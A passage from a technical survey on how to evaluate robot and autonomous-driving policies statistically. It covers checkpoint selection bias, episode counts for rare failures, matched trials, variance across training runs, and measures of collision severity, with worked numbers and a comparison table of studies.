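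Choosing the best saved version of a policy can create an apparent improvement by itself. *CuraEval* (2026) tested whether robots learn better from a selected subset of demonstrations. When the researchers took the best result from any saved version, with 50 attempts each, selecting demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final version, with 200 attempts, success was 80.5% without selecting demonstrations and 79.5% with it. They changed several parts of the procedure at once, so the choice of version may not explain the whole reversal.

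Grabowsky and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing among three versions on 20 validation episodes and then running new test episodes. But 20 episodes are too few to show which version has fewer rare failures.

### How many episodes

A test without failures doesn't establish that a policy is safe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 1% and n is 300, so 300 episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In a simulator, that includes checking whether the collision detector registers a light scrape.

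Comparing two policies takes more episodes. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each policy is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

| Failure rates | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | about 360 |
| 20% and 12% | about 330 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
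| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

The first row matches the 356 trials that *Physical AI* gives for telling success rates of 60% and 70% apart. Robot researchers typically run only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025).

Tests made up entirely of hazards need far fewer episodes than tests that wait for hazards to occur. If two policies fail in 10% and 5% of episodes with a speeding driver, comparing them takes about 430 such episodes per policy. If only one episode in 1,000 has a speeding driver and the rest are safe, the same comparison in ordinary traffic takes about 470,000 episodes per policy.

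Even among hazards, failures can be extremely rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing even one fall required over 300,000 random episodes, more than were used to train it. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell in random testing, so the researchers couldn't rank them.

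Their solution was to learn which starting positions made earlier, weaker versions of the policy fail, then use importance sampling to test those positions more often. In a driving game, this cut the number of episodes needed to roughly estimate the crash rate from 11,000 to 750. But the method works only if the finished policy fails in similar ways to the earlier ones. A fair comparison should also use failures from every policy to find these starting positions, because using only A's failures could miss a new kind of failure that the uncertainty input introduced in B.

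### Matched and independent trials

Running both policies on the same scenarios removes some of the chance variation from the comparison. Suppose the policies fail in 2% and 1% of scenarios, and the safer one fails only where the other also fails. Their outcomes then differ in 1% of scenarios, and the safer policy succeeds in all of those. Six such differences are enough for significance at the 5% level, because six coin flips all land the same way only 3.1% of the time. About 790 shared scenarios give an 80% chance of seeing at least six differences, compared with the 2,300 episodes per policy needed when each policy is tested separately. If the policies' failures are unrelated, using the same scenarios saves almost no episodes.

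Matching is never perfect. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) repeated 8,813 planned robot movements three times each, and 6.9% had mixed results even though the plan was identical. Repeating a scenario helps measure this randomness, but the repeats aren't independent trials.

For example, 30 junction layouts with ten episodes each make 300 episodes. If the correlation between episodes in the same layout is 0.5, they contain as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent ones. Observing no failures would then be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, rather than the 1% limit if all 300 were independent. *ForeSay* accounts for this correlation by adding up the three trials for each layout and analysing the 88 totals. It also repeats its main comparisons with the 26 original demonstrations as the units of analysis.

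The same reasoning applies to types of hazard. A thousand episodes with speeding drivers give a precise result for speeding drivers, but a claim about unfamiliar hazards in general needs many types of hazard. Even if the input helped with all five of five types, a simple two-sided sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06, so at least six types are needed to reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, similarly argues that, for robot hands, the support for claims about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. Of the 40 papers in that survey that report how many unfamiliar objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

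The interaction is the hardest quantity to measure, because its estimate combines the random errors of all four cells. With the invented collision rates of 20%, 12%, 10% and 9%, about 330 episodes per policy are enough to detect the difference between A and B, but detecting the interaction takes about 700 per cell. If D's rate were 6% instead of 9%, the interaction would be smaller and detecting it would take about 2,000 per cell. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives the number in its title by assuming that the interaction is half as large as the main effect and that its estimate has twice the standard error.

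Researchers shouldn't keep adding episodes until a difference becomes significant, because this makes false positives more likely. Snyder and colleagues' sequential test accounts for repeated checks and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

### Repeating the training

More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs. Two runs of the same method can produce quite different policies, because they start from different random weights and have different experiences. If R is the number of training runs per method, m is the number of test episodes for each, and σ is the standard deviation of the true failure rate between runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

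√(2 × [σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rm)])

Suppose that both methods have an average failure rate of 10% and that σ is 3 percentage points.

| Training runs per method | Test episodes per run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2.5 points |
| 12 | 250 | 1.4 points |

Running ten times as many episodes barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 3,000 episodes over 12 training runs nearly halves it. Matching the test scenarios reduces only the second term in the formula.

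Many published error ranges leave out variation between training runs. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) states that its intervals reflect only the choice of test cases, given the training runs observed. Abuelsamen recommends at least three training runs, but says that researchers should report the results of three as a range, not a confidence interval.

### Severity and distance

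A collision count does not distinguish a scrape from a serious crash. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to help calculate a driving policy's rewards. The policy receives no uncertainty estimate, but the tests show why severity matters. In one experiment, the researchers removed the collision penalty from training and compared their method with two others on ten new routes in CARLA.

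| | Collisions per episode | Speed at impact | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 0.53 | 3.91 km/h | 47% |
| VLM-RL | 0.13 | 4.59 km/h | 40% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.20 | 0.69 km/h | 50% |

VLM-RL had the fewest collisions, but its average impact speed was 4.59 km/h, almost seven times DriveVLM-RL's 0.69 km/h. The same car has about 44 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed, although neither speed is faster than walking pace.

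Three training runs on ten routes make only 30 episodes per method, so collision rates of 0.13 and 0.20 correspond to about four and six collisions, a difference that could easily be chance. The impact speeds also varied greatly between runs. The published spread implies that one of DriveVLM-RL's three runs had no collisions. If the researchers counted that run's impact speed as zero, as they seem to have done for another method, the average over the other two runs would be about 1.0 km/h.

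A fair test must also measure distance travelled, because a policy can avoid collisions by barely moving. In the main experiment, a policy whose only reward was a penalty for colliding had a collision rate of 8% during training, compared with 19% for DriveVLM-RL. But it travelled only 14 metres per episode and had 131 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.6 for DriveVLM-RL. Another method had no collisions in the tests because it hardly moved, and it completed no routes.

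A policy can also have low-speed collisions and still perform poorly. Across four unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL's average impact speed was 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for both VLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO. But it completed only 5.8% of routes, while VLM-RL completed 6.8% and ChatScene-PPO 14.3%. A fair test should therefore measure collisions per episode and per kilometre, impact speeds, timeouts and success rates. It should also record how often u was high while the policy still had time to act, to distinguish cases where u didn't rise in time from cases where it did but the policy failed to respond.

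Graded outcomes can also reduce the number of trials a test needs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures with more than two outcomes. Abuelsamen cites a comparison that needed 80 trials when each was scored as a success or failure, but only 18 with a continuous score. Impact speed could be part of such a score, as long as the researchers fix the weights in advance.

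### How the main studies compare

Fan and colleagues' study comes closest of those in the table to meeting all four requirements, but their uncertainty estimate also changed the reward and the randomness of the robots' actions.

| Study | Policy received the uncertainty? | Simulator or data held fixed? | Scenarios held out and rare? | Failures and success both reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabowsky and colleagues: missing cars | Yes, an exact code | Yes | No | Success only |
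| Brunner and colleagues: walking robot | Yes | Yes | No | No, refusals only |
| Fan and colleagues: narrowed laser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues: crowds | Yes | Yes | Only for the version with a training constraint | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues: uncertain maps | Yes | Yes | No | Failures only |
| Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues: new mazes | Yes, as a belief | Yes | No | Success only |
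| Grooten and colleagues: unusual racing cars | No, an estimate without its reliability | Yes | Yes | Success only |
| Hoel and colleagues (2021): speeding drivers | No, a trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filos and colleagues: CARNOVEL roads | No, a planner | Yes | Yes | Yes, as trips without accidents |
| Theocharous and colleagues: added near-crashes | No | No | No | Failures only |
| Marvi and colleagues: confusing traffic | No | No | No | Yes |
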